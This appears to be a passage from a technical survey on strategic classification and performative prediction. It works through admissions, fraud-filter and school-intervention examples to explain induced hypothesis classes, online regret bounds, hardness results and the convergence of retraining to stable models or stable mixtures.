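University applicants only want to get in, whereas an adversary that alters inputs to cause errors would just as readily make qualified applicants look unqualified. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its standard form. The learner publishes a rule h. Each person sees the rule and can change their features from x to z at a cost c(x, z). They do so if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth to them. Their true label stays the same. For example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school started admitting pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

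*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) points out that only unqualified people's changes can hurt the learner. When a qualified applicant changes their features to get in, the learner accepts someone it would otherwise have wrongly rejected.

### Raising the threshold

Suppose a university admits applicants based on a test score from 0 to 100. Uncoached scores are evenly spread, and applicants who would score at least 70 without coaching are qualified. Coaching adds up to 10 points without making anyone a better student, and applicants buy it if it would get them in. With a threshold of 70, everyone with an uncoached score of at least 60 gets in, so 10% of decisions are wrong. With a threshold of 80, only applicants with an uncoached score of at least 70 get in, so no decision is wrong. This works only if qualified applicants who need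 coaching also buy it. If nobody did, the threshold of 80 would wrongly reject 10% of applicants.

A worst-case adversary would be much harder to deal with. If it could move every score by up to 10 points in either direction, every threshold would have a robust loss of at least 20%. With a threshold of 80, for instance, it could push every qualified applicant who scored below 90 under the threshold.

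Raising the threshold by exactly 10 points restores accuracy because coaching adds the same amount for everyone, the university knows that amount, and the raised threshold is still within the scale. If only applicants with scores of 95 or more were qualified, the threshold would have to be 105, which nobody can reach.

Now suppose that half the applicants can afford 10 points of coaching and the other half only 4. A threshold of 80 rejects qualified applicants in the poorer half who would score between 70 and 76 without coaching. A threshold of 74 admits unqualified applicants in the richer half who would score between 64 and 70 without it. The loss is 3% either way, and no other threshold does better, so choosing between the two only determines which applicants are misclassified. Even when a higher threshold removes every error, some qualified applicants have to pay for coaching they wouldn't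 otherwise have needed.

### When a threshold on cost is enough

Hardt and colleagues extend this approach to many features when costs are separable. In the simplest separable case, each set of features has a value, and the cost of changing from one set to another is the new value minus the old one, or zero if the new value is lower. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

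People choose the cheapest features that the rule accepts, so the price of those features determines who gets in. If they cost $500, the rule can also accept everything more expensive without changing who gets in, because anyone with more expensive features could switch to the $500 ones for free. The learner therefore only has to find the best price threshold. It can do this by trying different thresholds on its sample and working out who would get in under each.

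This is quick to compute, and it works whatever determines who is qualified, even if that would be hard to learn from a fixed distribution. However, it is only guaranteed to come close to the best accuracy any rule can achieve once people respond, which may be poor. If books were free and the school looked at nothing else, it could only admit everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

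### The induced class

For more general costs, let N(x) be the set of features that a person starting at x can reach at a price they are willing to pay, including x itself. The induced hypothesis h′ describes what h does once people respond:

h′(x) = 1 if h(z) = 1 for some z in N(x), and h′(x) = 0 otherwise.

In the admissions example, a threshold of 80 induces a threshold of 70. The loss of h after people respond equals the ordinary loss of h′ on their original features. If the learner knows N and has a sample of original features, its task is ordinary PAC learning with the induced class H′ in place of H. The VC dimension of H′ determines whether the learner can succeed and how many examples it needs. Sundaram and colleagues introduced a more general version, the strategic VC dimension, in 2021.

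For thresholds, the VC dimension is 1 both before and after people respond. For linear rules, if everyone can move the same distance in any direction, the response only shifts the boundary, so the dimension stays the same. These two examples don't rule out that small moves could make another simple class much more complicated.

### How a simple class can become unlearnable

Filmus and colleagues disprove this guess. The smallest interesting case of their construction has four hypotheses, one for each subset of {1, 2}. Each accepts only the numbers listed for it in the second column below. The last two columns give the result for two people who can each move by up to 1/3.

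| Hypothesis | Numbers it accepts | Person at 1⅓ | Person at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | None | Stays out | Stays out |
| {1} | 1.1 | Gets in | Stays out |
| {2} | 2.01 | Stays out | Gets in |
| {1, 2} | 1.11 and 2.11 | Gets in | Gets in |

The digits after the decimal point encode the subset. A 1 in the first decimal place means the subset contains 1, and a 1 in the second means it contains 2. No two hypotheses therefore accept the same number. To shatter a pair of numbers, the class would need one hypothesis that accepts both and another that accepts only one of them, so both hypotheses would accept that one. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

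Once people can move, the person at 1⅓ can reach anything from 1 to 1⅔, and the person at 2⅓ can reach anything from 2 to 2⅔. Under the hypothesis for {1}, the person at 1⅓ gets in by moving to 1.1, which the person at 2⅓ can't reach. Under the hypothesis for {2}, only the person at 2⅓ gets in, by moving to 2.01. Under the hypothesis for {1, 2}, both get in, by moving to 1.11 and 2.11. The induced class labels these two people in all four possible ways, so its VC dimension is 2.

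The same construction works for any n, with 2^n hypotheses and n people at 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on. The code keeps the original hypotheses from overlapping, but someone at 1⅓ gets the same result whether a rule accepts 1.1 or 1.11. Filmus and colleagues also build a single class of VC dimension 1 whose induced class has infinite VC dimension for every reach above zero.

Their coding idea comes from the class that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro used in 2019 to show that proper learners can fail against bounded alterations. A majority vote solved that problem, but here even an improper learner fails. If a large group of people that the induced class shatters is labeled at random, some hypothesis gets every label right once people respond, but the labels in the sample give no information about anyone else. Under the robust loss, a perfect hypothesis must also label the original features correctly, so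 the VC dimension of H limits the possible labels. When people respond in their own interest, a perfect hypothesis can reject a qualified person's original features, as long as that person can reach features that it accepts.

### Classes that stay learnable

Practical rules don't usually encode information in decimal digits. Filmus and colleagues prove that the induced class is learnable if one formula with a fixed number of numerical parameters defines all the hypotheses, and another formula defines what each person can reach. The formulas can use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms and logical terms such as "and" and "there exists". The result covers linear and polynomial rules, decision trees of limited depth, neural networks with common activation functions, and most standard measures of distance. It also allows some people to move further than others, if such a formula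 gives the distance.

The proof starts by writing "there exists a z such that x can reach z and h accepts z" as a formula. It has the same k parameters as the original hypotheses. A result from mathematical logic then implies that the induced class can label m points in at most about m^k ways, so its VC dimension is finite. In the realizable case, a learner that minimises training loss over the induced class needs at most on the order of

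(k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K)/ε

examples, where K depends on the class and the costs. The proof doesn't give a value for K. For rules and costs defined by polynomial inequalities without "there exists", Filmus and colleagues do give an explicit bound on the VC dimension, on the order of k²n log D for n features, where D measures the size of the formulas. Their theorems exclude costs that oscillate forever, such as those based on a sine wave.

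### Learning from one applicant at a time

An online learner may never see anyone's original features. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study a game in which the learner publishes a rule each round, an adversary chooses a person, and the person responds. The learner then sees the person's changed features and true label. Its regret is the number of errors it makes beyond those the best fixed hypothesis would have made if the same people had responded to that hypothesis. Let Δ be the largest number of other feature sets any one person can switch to.

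The halving algorithm can fail completely in this game, even in the realizable case. Suppose there are 100 certificates, and an applicant without one can obtain any one of them. Each hypothesis accepts only the holders of one particular certificate. A qualified applicant arrives without a certificate. For every certificate, 99 of the 100 hypotheses reject its holders, so the majority vote rejects everyone and the applicant has no reason to obtain one. The vote is wrong, but the learner can't eliminate any hypothesis, because under each one the applicant would have obtained the right certificate and been accepted. The adversary can therefore send the same applicant forever and cause a mistake every time.

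Ahmadi, Blum and Yang fix this by accepting any features that at least a 1/(Δ + 2) share of the remaining hypotheses accept. Each error then eliminates at least that share of them, so the learner makes at most (Δ + 2) ln|H| errors. With a million hypotheses and ten possible changes per person (Δ = 10), this bound is about 166 errors. Some dependence on Δ is unavoidable, since an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 99 errors in the certificate example.

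Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, give the exact number of errors for every class and every set of possible changes. They start from the fact that rejections give more information than acceptances. A person the learner rejects hasn't moved, so the learner sees their original features, whereas a person it accepts at z could have started at any point from which they could reach z.

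Their version of the mistake tree has more branches than Littlestone's. At each branching point x, one branch represents wrongly rejecting a qualified person at x. The others represent wrongly accepting an unqualified person at x or at one of the places that someone at x can reach. For every path down the tree, some hypothesis in H must be consistent with all the errors along it:

- After a wrong rejection at x, the hypothesis must let in a person who starts at x.
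- After a wrong acceptance at z, it must keep out at least one person who could have moved to z.

The strategic Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. It equals the number of errors the best deterministic learner makes in the realizable case.

The optimal learner keeps a version space of dimension k and accepts a point z exactly when a wrong acceptance there would lower the dimension, so every wrong acceptance lowers it. If the learner wrongly rejects someone at x, it must have rejected every point within their reach, which means a wrong acceptance at any of those points would have left the dimension at k. By the same tree argument as for the Standard Optimal Algorithm, the wrong rejection and these hypothetical wrong acceptances can't all leave the dimension at k, so the wrong rejection must lower it.

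If everyone can switch to any features, the dimension is at most 1, even for an infinite class, because every hypothesis then accepts either everyone or no one, and a single error shows which is right.

### Whether people see the draw

In the agnostic case, an adversary can again make a deterministic learner err in every round, so the learner needs to randomise by drawing its rule from a mixture. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang compare two versions of the game. In both, the adversary knows the mixture but must choose a person before the learner draws the rule. The versions differ in whether that person responds to the mixture or to the drawn rule.

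Keeping the draw secret helped the learner in the example of the bank's two fraud filters, but here revealing it helps. The learner's regret can grow more slowly than T if people see the drawn rule before they respond, whereas the adversary can force linear regret if people respond to the mixture.

In the certificate example, an even mixture of the 100 hypotheses gives the holder of any one certificate only a 1% chance of getting in, so a qualified applicant who knows only the mixture is almost always rejected. An applicant who sees the drawn rule can obtain the certificate it requires and get in. The mixture's expected loss is then the average loss of its members, as the multiplicative weights proof requires.

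The learner still doesn't see how people would have responded to other hypotheses. It can find out by accepting everyone in a few random rounds, when nobody has a reason to change their features. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang used this to get regret on the order of T^(3/4) against adaptive adversaries, ignoring logarithms. Hutton and colleagues also learned from every rejection, which reduced the regret to √(T log|H|), the same rate as when nobody responds. A proper learner, which can't accept everyone unless H contains that rule, can't always match this rate.

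For the realizable case, Hutton and colleagues prove that randomising helps less in long games. If d is the ordinary Littlestone dimension, then on some problems every learner, randomised or not, makes at least on the order of min(√(Td), dΔ) errors in T rounds. Once T exceeds about dΔ², this bound is on the order of dΔ, and deterministic learners already come within a logarithmic factor of it. For d = 1 and Δ = 100, that threshold is about 10,000 rounds.

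If people come from a fixed distribution and the learner already knows it, secrecy can help again. A random mixture of rules can have a lower loss than its best member, but only if people can't see which rule is drawn. This is partly because an uncertain reward is worth less effort. An applicant who would buy 10 points of coaching for a guaranteed place might buy only 5 for a 50% chance of one. In one simulation in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, the best single rule had a loss of 43%, compared with 34% for the best even mixture of two rules. Hiding a single fixed rule can work even better at first, but the advantage disappears once people share a few observations of its decisions.

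### How hard it is to find the best rule

Even a learner that knows everyone's features, labels and costs may be unable to compute a good rule. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, it is NP-hard to find a rule whose accuracy is within |X|^(−η) of the best possible, where |X| is the size of the population and η is any positive constant. This remains true when the costs behave like distances. The learner can't easily decide whether to accept each set of features separately, because accepting one set can let in many people who change their features to match it.

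A learner could settle for local search, changing its decision on one set of features at a time as long as its accuracy improves. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding a rule that no single change improves is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of problems in which step-by-step improvement always reaches a solution but can take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest of these problems.

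The proof uses the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that moving any one point to the other group wouldn't increase the total weight of the connections between the groups. Anagnostides and colleagues represent each point by a set of features and each connection by a qualified person. The learner has to reject that person's original features, because a more common type of unqualified person can copy them. The qualified person can still get in by switching to the features of the point at either end of the connection, if the learner accepts those. Accepting a point's features lets in all the qualified people connected to it, along with an unqualified person who already has those features. With suitable weights, changing the decision on a point's features improves accuracy exactly when moving that point to the other group increases the total weight between the groups.

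### When people really improve

The models so far have assumed that changing features never makes anyone more qualified. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) separates features that affect a person's qualifications from those that are only signs of them. For example, studying more can make someone a better student, but opening another credit card doesn't make them more likely to repay a loan.

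*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) considers people who respond only by making real improvements. Suppose applicants can learn enough of the material to raise their scores by up to 10 points, and anyone who reaches 70 becomes qualified. Every threshold from 70 to 80 then has zero loss, because everyone it admits is qualified and everyone who was already qualified can get in. When applicants were only gaming the test, 80 was the only threshold with zero loss.

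The university can therefore reach a loss of exactly zero from a finite sample, which is impossible for thresholds in ordinary PAC learning. It sets its threshold at the lowest qualified score in its sample, which works if at least one sampled applicant scored between 70 and 80. If scores are evenly spread, 29 applicants are enough to make this at least 95% likely.

Real improvement can also make learning harder. In one of Attias and colleagues' examples, scaled to our test, every score from 25 to 75 is qualified except one unknown value, b. People outside that range can move to any score, while people inside it can't move. A random sample almost certainly doesn't reveal b. If the university accepts b by mistake, everyone outside the range might move there, making half of its decisions wrong. If it accepts only a small part of the range to avoid b, it rejects many qualified people who can't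 move. No learner can get its expected loss below 25%, although the class is easy to learn when nobody moves.

This can't happen if the overlap of any two hypotheses in the class is also in the class, as with intervals and rectangles. The learner can then choose the smallest hypothesis that contains all the qualified examples, and that hypothesis never accepts anyone unqualified. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives another example in which a finite strategic VC dimension is not enough.

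The learner also needs to know whether people would be qualified after changing their features, and a sample of their original features and labels may not show this. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes the learner can look up the probability that a person with any given features is qualified. Under that assumption, linear rules on n features are learnable even in the agnostic case, because the relevant VC dimension is below 11(n + 1).

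## When the data respond to the deployed model in an unknown way

The university in the admissions examples knew how much coaching would help and what applicants would pay for it, so it could work out who would get in under each threshold. Many learners don't know how their data will change in response to the model they deploy. A bank that charges high interest to borrowers it considers risky makes them more likely to default, and traffic predictions change which roads people take. Let θ be the list of numbers that defines a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data after the model is deployed. The bank can find out what D(θ) looks like only by deploying θ.

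Such a learner can still aim for a stable model, one that retraining on the data it produces would leave unchanged.

### Why stable models exist

In Carey's model, the learner chooses a model θ from a closed, bounded and convex set W. Let B(θ) be the set of models in W with the lowest expected loss on D(θ). A model θ* is stable if it belongs to B(θ*).

If the model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1 and there are no ties, we can plot B(θ) as a curve against θ. At θ = 0 the curve is on or above the diagonal, where B(θ) = θ, because no model is below 0. At θ = 1 it is on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no jumps, it meets the diagonal somewhere, and the model at that point is stable.

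Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to many parameters and to ties. It guarantees a θ* that belongs to B(θ*) if B meets three conditions:

- **B(θ) is never empty.** A continuous loss always reaches its minimum on a closed and bounded set.
- **B(θ) is convex.** The expected loss is an average of convex losses, so it is convex too. If two models both reach its minimum, so does every model between them.
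- **B has no gaps at its limits.** If a series of models approaches θ, and best fits to their distributions approach some model v, then v is a best fit to D(θ). This follows from Berge's maximum theorem, because the expected losses change continuously with θ.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had a similar result in 1954. They argued that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note in their survey *Performative Prediction* that this requires only that outcomes respond continuously to predictions.

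### Where the proof breaks

A worst-case adversary doesn't respond continuously. The bank in the earlier example uses filter h1 with probability p and h2 otherwise. Fraudsters who want to cause the greatest loss send fraud of kind A when p is below 1/3 and kind B when p is above it. The best fit to A is p = 1 and the best fit to B is p = 0. If the fraudsters always send a single kind, the best fit never equals the p that the bank deployed, so no p is stable. At p = 1/3 they could send a mix of 7/12 A and 5/12 B, which would make 1/3 a best fit, but they have no particular reason to, since every mix causes the same loss at that p.

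The loss may also be non-convex, as it is for the fraud filter. A tiny change in the mix of transfers can then move the best threshold from $300 to $700, even if every threshold in between is worse. Learners often train on a convex substitute, such as the squared loss, but the proof then guarantees only a model that is stable for the substitute.

In neural networks, even the squared loss is not convex in the weights, although it is convex in the predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data distribution as a response to the network's predictions instead of its weights. This seems natural, since people usually react to a network's predictions and never see its weights. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, object that the resulting guarantee still requires the gradient of the loss to be bounded, which may not be true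 in complex applications.

Even when the conditions hold, the proof doesn't show how to find the stable model. For Carey's model, it was an open question in 2017 in which cases a learner can find one efficiently. Most of the answer came in 2026.

### What happens when the learner keeps retraining

In their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues studied the obvious way to look for a stable model, which is to deploy a model, fit a new one to the data that result, and repeat:

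θ_(t+1) = the model with the lowest expected loss on D(θ_t).

For example, suppose a company decides each year how much of a product to make. Making θ units costs θ²/2 and each unit sells for a price z, so the company's loss, cost minus revenue, is θ²/2 − θz. At a fixed price, the best choice is θ = z. This product, like a telephone, is more useful when more people own it, so the price is z = 1 + θ/4. The company doesn't know this, and each year it makes the amount that would have been best at last year's price.

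| Year | Amount made, θ | Price, z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.3125 | −0.859 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | 1.328 | −0.882 |
| In the limit | 1.333 | 1.333 | −0.889 |

The amounts converge to the stable model, 4/3, but the company could do better. Once the price responds, its loss is θ²/2 − θ(1 + θ/4), or θ²/4 − θ. The optimal model is θ = 2, where this loss reaches its minimum of −1. This model isn't stable, because at θ = 2 the price is 1.5, and the company would expect from its data that cutting production to 1.5 would lower its loss to −1.125. But the cut would lower the price to 1.375, and the loss would be −0.9375.

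Retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose more supply lowers the price instead, with z = 1 − θ. A company that makes nothing sees a price of 1, so it makes 1 unit the next year. The price then falls to 0, and the company goes back to making nothing. This cycle repeats forever, with losses alternating between 0 and 0.5, although there is a stable model at θ = 1/2 with a loss of −0.125. Fitting to the average of all past prices would converge here, because the company would make 0, then 1, then 1/2 every year after that.

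### When retraining converges

The two examples differ in how strongly the price responds. Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* s limits how far the distribution moves when the model changes. If two models are a distance r apart, the earth mover's distance between their distributions is at most s·r. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
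- The *smoothness* β limits how much the data affect the slope of the loss. Moving an example z by a distance r changes the gradient in θ by at most β·r.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as θ changes. A straight line has γ = 0.

Let ρ = sβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

To prove this, let u and u′ be the best fits to the distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) for two models θ and θ′, and let F and F′ be the expected losses on those distributions. We compare the slopes of F and F′ at u′, in the direction from u to u′.

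1. F has its minimum at u and curves upward at a rate of at least γ, so its slope at u′ is at least γ times the distance from u to u′.
2. F′ has its minimum at u′, so moving from u′ back toward u can't reduce it. Its slope at u′, in the direction away from u, is therefore at most zero.
3. F and F′ average the same loss over two distributions, and these are at most s times the distance from θ to θ′ apart. The two slopes therefore differ by at most sβ times that distance.

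Putting these together, γ times the distance from u to u′ is at most sβ times the distance from θ to θ′. Dividing by γ gives

distance from u to u′ ≤ ρ × distance from θ to θ′.

When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most ρ times what it was. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining converges to the same point from any starting model, and after t rounds the distance to that point is at most ρ^t times the initial distance.

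In the telephone example, β and γ are both 1 and s is 1/4, so ρ = 1/4. The company's distance from 4/3 is 1/3 in the second year, 1/12 in the third and 1/48 in the fourth. Five rounds of retraining reduce the distance by a factor of about a thousand. With ρ = 0.99, the same reduction could take almost 700 rounds. In the example where supply lowers the price, ρ is exactly 1, and retraining never reduces the distance.

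Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weakly the data respond to the model. Suppose the loss is θz, where the model θ is between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the data z = θ/1000. The only stable model is 0. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, z is positive and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes z negative, so the best fit becomes 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Because the loss has no curvature, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the range to the other.

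A learner can reduce ρ by adding a penalty on large parameters, because the penalty increases the loss's upward curvature. Zhong and colleagues do something similar with a classifier that can draw curved boundaries but still has a convex loss. The user chooses a number C, which sets how much errors count relative to the penalty. Retraining the classifier converges if C times the sensitivity, which they measure through prediction errors, is below 1.

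But a penalty also moves the stable model. If the telephone company adds θ²/2 to its loss, ρ falls to 1/8, but the stable amount drops from 1.333 to 0.571 and the company's actual loss rises to −0.49. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty can also remove the equilibria that made the problem worth solving.

### How hard it is to find one stable model

When ρ is 1 or more, retraining can fail, but another method might work. With one parameter and a continuous best fit, bisection is enough. The learner deploys the midpoint of the range, checks whether the best fit is higher or lower than the deployed value, and keeps the half on that side.

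A version of this works for any number of parameters when ρ is at most 1, because the best fits to two models are then no further apart than the models. Since the best fit to a stable model θ* is θ* itself, the best fit to any θ is at least as close to θ* as θ is. Each deployment therefore rules out every point closer to θ than to the best fit to θ. When supply lowers the price, deploying 0 gives a best fit of 1, which rules out everything below 1/2. Deploying 1 gives a best fit of 0, which rules out everything above 1/2, so after two deployments the learner knows that the stable model is 1/2.

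Anagnostides and colleagues use cuts of this kind in the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for shrinking a region around a solution. If the learner can compute exact best fits, the method finds a solution that is stable to within ε in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε), where d is now the number of parameters. The method still works when ρ is very slightly above 1.

They prove that the problem is PPAD-complete just beyond that. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest of them. Finding a stable model is one of these hardest problems, as is finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. For a tolerance of 0.001, the problem is already this hard when ρ is about 1.07. The result holds even when the loss is half the squared distance between θ and z, and z is a constant plus a linear function of θ.

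The basic idea of the proof uses the company's loss, now with many parameters. The best fit to D(θ) is then simply z, so whoever designs the response also designs the best fit. Take any hard problem of finding a point that a function T leaves unchanged, and set

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is small. A stable model has z = θ, which means T(θ) = θ, so finding it solves the hard problem. Because z mostly just copies θ, the sensitivity is barely above 1. The catch is that a small λ also hides errors in the solution, since a θ within ε of its best fit may be as much as ε/λ away from T(θ). The learner therefore has to find the stable model to a higher accuracy as ρ gets closer to 1.

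The PPAD-completeness result rules out an efficient algorithm only if PPAD's hardest problems are hard, which nobody has proved. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't need this assumption. If a learner can find out about the response only by deploying models and seeing which model best fits the resulting data, some problems with ρ just above 1 require a number of deployments exponential in d, even at a fixed level of accuracy. So no retraining method can efficiently find a single stable model in general.

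Finding a stable model may be easier in particular applications. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect this is true of the standard form of strategic classification, where people change their features to get accepted, but how hard the problem is there remains open. Looking for an optimal model instead wouldn't avoid the difficulty, since even a locally optimal rule is PLS-hard to find in that setting.

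### When no single model is stable

The assumption that the data respond continuously to the model is also questionable, because people often act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff. For example, schools may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the chance of graduating jumps at such a cutoff.

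In an extreme case, suppose a student gets help if the predicted chance θ is at most 1/2. With help the student certainly graduates, and without it the student certainly doesn't. The outcome is then

z = 1 if θ ≤ 1/2, and z = 0 otherwise.

If the loss is (z − θ)², the best fit to z = 1 is a prediction of 1, which stops the help and makes z = 0. The best fit to z = 0 is a prediction of 0, which brings the help back. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no single model is stable. The optimal prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25.

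Farina and Perdomo solve this by letting the learner draw its model from a mixture of models. The data then respond to the model it drew. The mixture is stable to within ε if its average loss is at most ε above that of the best single model on the same data.

An even mixture of 0.5 and 0.51 is stable to within about 0.005. When the school draws 0.5, the student gets help and graduates, for a loss of 0.25. When it draws 0.51, the student gets no help and doesn't graduate, for a loss of 0.2601. The average loss is about 0.255. Half the students in the resulting data graduate, so the best single prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, which is about 0.005 lower than the mixture's.

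Using 0.501 instead of 0.51 would reduce the gap to about 0.0005, but no mixture reduces it to zero. Every model has a loss of at least 0.25, and the best single prediction on the pooled data has a loss of at most 0.25. The two losses could be equal only if the school always predicted exactly 0.5, but then every student would graduate and a prediction of 1 would have zero loss.

### Why low regret gives a stable mixture

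To find such mixtures in general, the learner can use any deterministic algorithm that guarantees low regret against an adaptive adversary. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm chooses a model θ_t, and the learner deploys it.
2. The learner observes one example z_t drawn from D(θ_t).
3. The algorithm treats the loss on z_t as if an adversary had chosen it, and updates.

After T rounds, the learner forms a mixture that gives θ_1, ..., θ_T equal probability. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the algorithm's regret is at most R, this mixture is stable to within R/T, averaging over the random examples. They assume that the loss is bounded, but they assume nothing about how the data respond.

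The proof is short. By the definition of regret, the total loss of the deployed models on the observed examples is at most R more than the total loss of any fixed model θ′ on the same examples. The algorithm chooses θ_t before the example z_t is drawn, so on average the loss on z_t equals the expected loss on D(θ_t), both for θ_t and for θ′. Dividing by T gives

average of L_D(θ_t)(θ_t) ≤ average of L_D(θ_t)(θ′) + R/T,

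which is the definition of a stable mixture. Like regret, stability ignores how the data would have responded to θ′, which is why low regret is enough for it.

Retraining on all the data so far is a low-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. If the school first predicts 0 and then predicts the average outcome so far, its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. From the third prediction on, every second one is 1/2, and the others approach 1/2 from above. In this example, the mixture's loss also approaches the optimal 0.25. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each example, has low regret for any convex loss with bounded gradients.

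This table, adapted from Farina and Perdomo, compares single models with mixtures. The right-hand column shows how the stability gap shrinks with the number of deployments T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Loss and response | A single stable model | Gap of a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex loss, ρ below 1 | Retraining finds it | 1/T |
| Strongly convex loss, ρ well above 1 | Exists but is PPAD-complete to find | 1/T |
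| Any convex loss, any response | May not exist | 1/√T |
| Squared or logarithmic loss with a linear model, any response | May not exist | 1/T |

Some convexity is still necessary. Suppose θ is between 0 and 1, the data always match the model (z = θ), and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Every model then has the highest possible loss on its own data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, show that every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4 in this case.

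The low-regret theorem also covers several learners whose models affect each other's data, such as competing navigation apps. If each uses a low-regret algorithm, then on the combined record of what they all deployed, none of them could have done much better with a different fixed model. The same argument works when the data depend on every model deployed so far. For example, years of a music service's recommendations may shape its listeners' tastes. In that case, the guarantee applies to the particular sequence of models deployed, and there may be no mixture of models that would stay stable in future.

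### How many deployments are necessary

In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish updating a model from deploying it, because only deployment changes the data. Deploying a model also often takes more resources than updating it. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of examples a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. With a low-regret algorithm, the number of deployments can grow as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. For a tolerance of 1%, 1/ε² is 10,000.

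Their second paper, from September 2026, reduces the number to about d·log(1/ε) for any convex loss and any response. The algorithm has two stages:

1. **Deploy and cut.** Keep a region of candidate models, and deploy one near its centre. Use the resulting data to estimate the direction in which the loss falls, then discard the part of the region on the other side of the deployed model. Repeat until the region is very small.
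2. **Choose the weights.** Find the mixture of the deployed models that leaves the least room for any other model to do better. This is a calculation on data the learner already has, so it needs no further deployments.

The second stage works because of the minimax theorem. If some model were clearly better than each deployed model on the data that deployed model produced, it and a small ball of models around it would have remained after all the cuts. Once the region is too small to contain such a ball, no such model can exist. The theorem then guarantees a single set of weights on the deployed models under which no alternative does much better on average.

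In the school example, the first deployment is 1/2. The student graduates, so the loss decreases as the prediction rises, and the school keeps the range from 1/2 to 1. It then deploys 3/4, the student doesn't graduate, and it keeps the range from 1/2 to 3/4. The next deployments are 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The seventh is about 0.508, and an even mixture of 0.5 and 0.508 is stable to within 0.004. Retraining on all past data and mixing the models equally would take more than 700 deployments to get that close.

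Farina and Perdomo also prove that no algorithm can use substantially fewer deployments in the worst case when ε is below about 1/d. They construct problems in which deploying a model reveals only the value and slope of an unknown convex function at that point. The average of any stable mixture nearly minimises the function, so known limits on how fast an algorithm can minimise such functions also limit how few deployments it can use.

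For a model with 10 parameters and a tolerance of 1%, d·log(1/ε) is about 46, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The social media platform might make that many deployments in a year or two. With 1,000 parameters, the figure is about 4,600. A low-regret algorithm could then be the better choice if the loss is strongly convex, because its number of deployments grows roughly as 1/ε and doesn't depend directly on d. Neither guarantee applies to large neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in the weights.

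### From a mixture back to a single model

If ρ is at most 1, the learner can deploy a single model instead of randomising. Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a model that is stable to within the same ε. Strong convexity makes the average model's loss lower than the models' average loss, by an amount that depends on how spread out the models are. The change in the data can offset this gain but not exceed it when ρ is at most 1. This is the first method that finds a single stable model from a finite sample when ρ is exactly 1.

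The theorem requires a slightly stronger kind of stability, defined using the gradients of the loss. The September algorithm provides it if the learner collects enough data at each deployment, but an ordinary stable mixture may not have it. Suppose θ is between 0 and 1, z = 2θ/3, and the loss is half the squared difference between θ and z, so the only stable model is θ = 0. A mixture that uses θ = 0 a quarter of the time and θ = 1 otherwise is perfectly stable in the ordinary sense. But its average, θ = 0.75, isn't stable, because it produces z = 0.5, which θ = 0.5 fits best.

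When ρ is above 1, averaging can fail badly. The average of 0.5 and 0.51 is 0.505. At that prediction, no student gets help and none graduates, so a prediction of 0 would have been perfect on those data.

### Stable does not mean accurate

The school's mixture is nearly stable because no other fixed prediction does much better on the same data. Its loss is still about 0.25, the same as predicting 50% every time. The optimal model is no more accurate in this case, but a stable model can also be much worse than the optimal one, as the lenient filter was in the game with the fraud ring.

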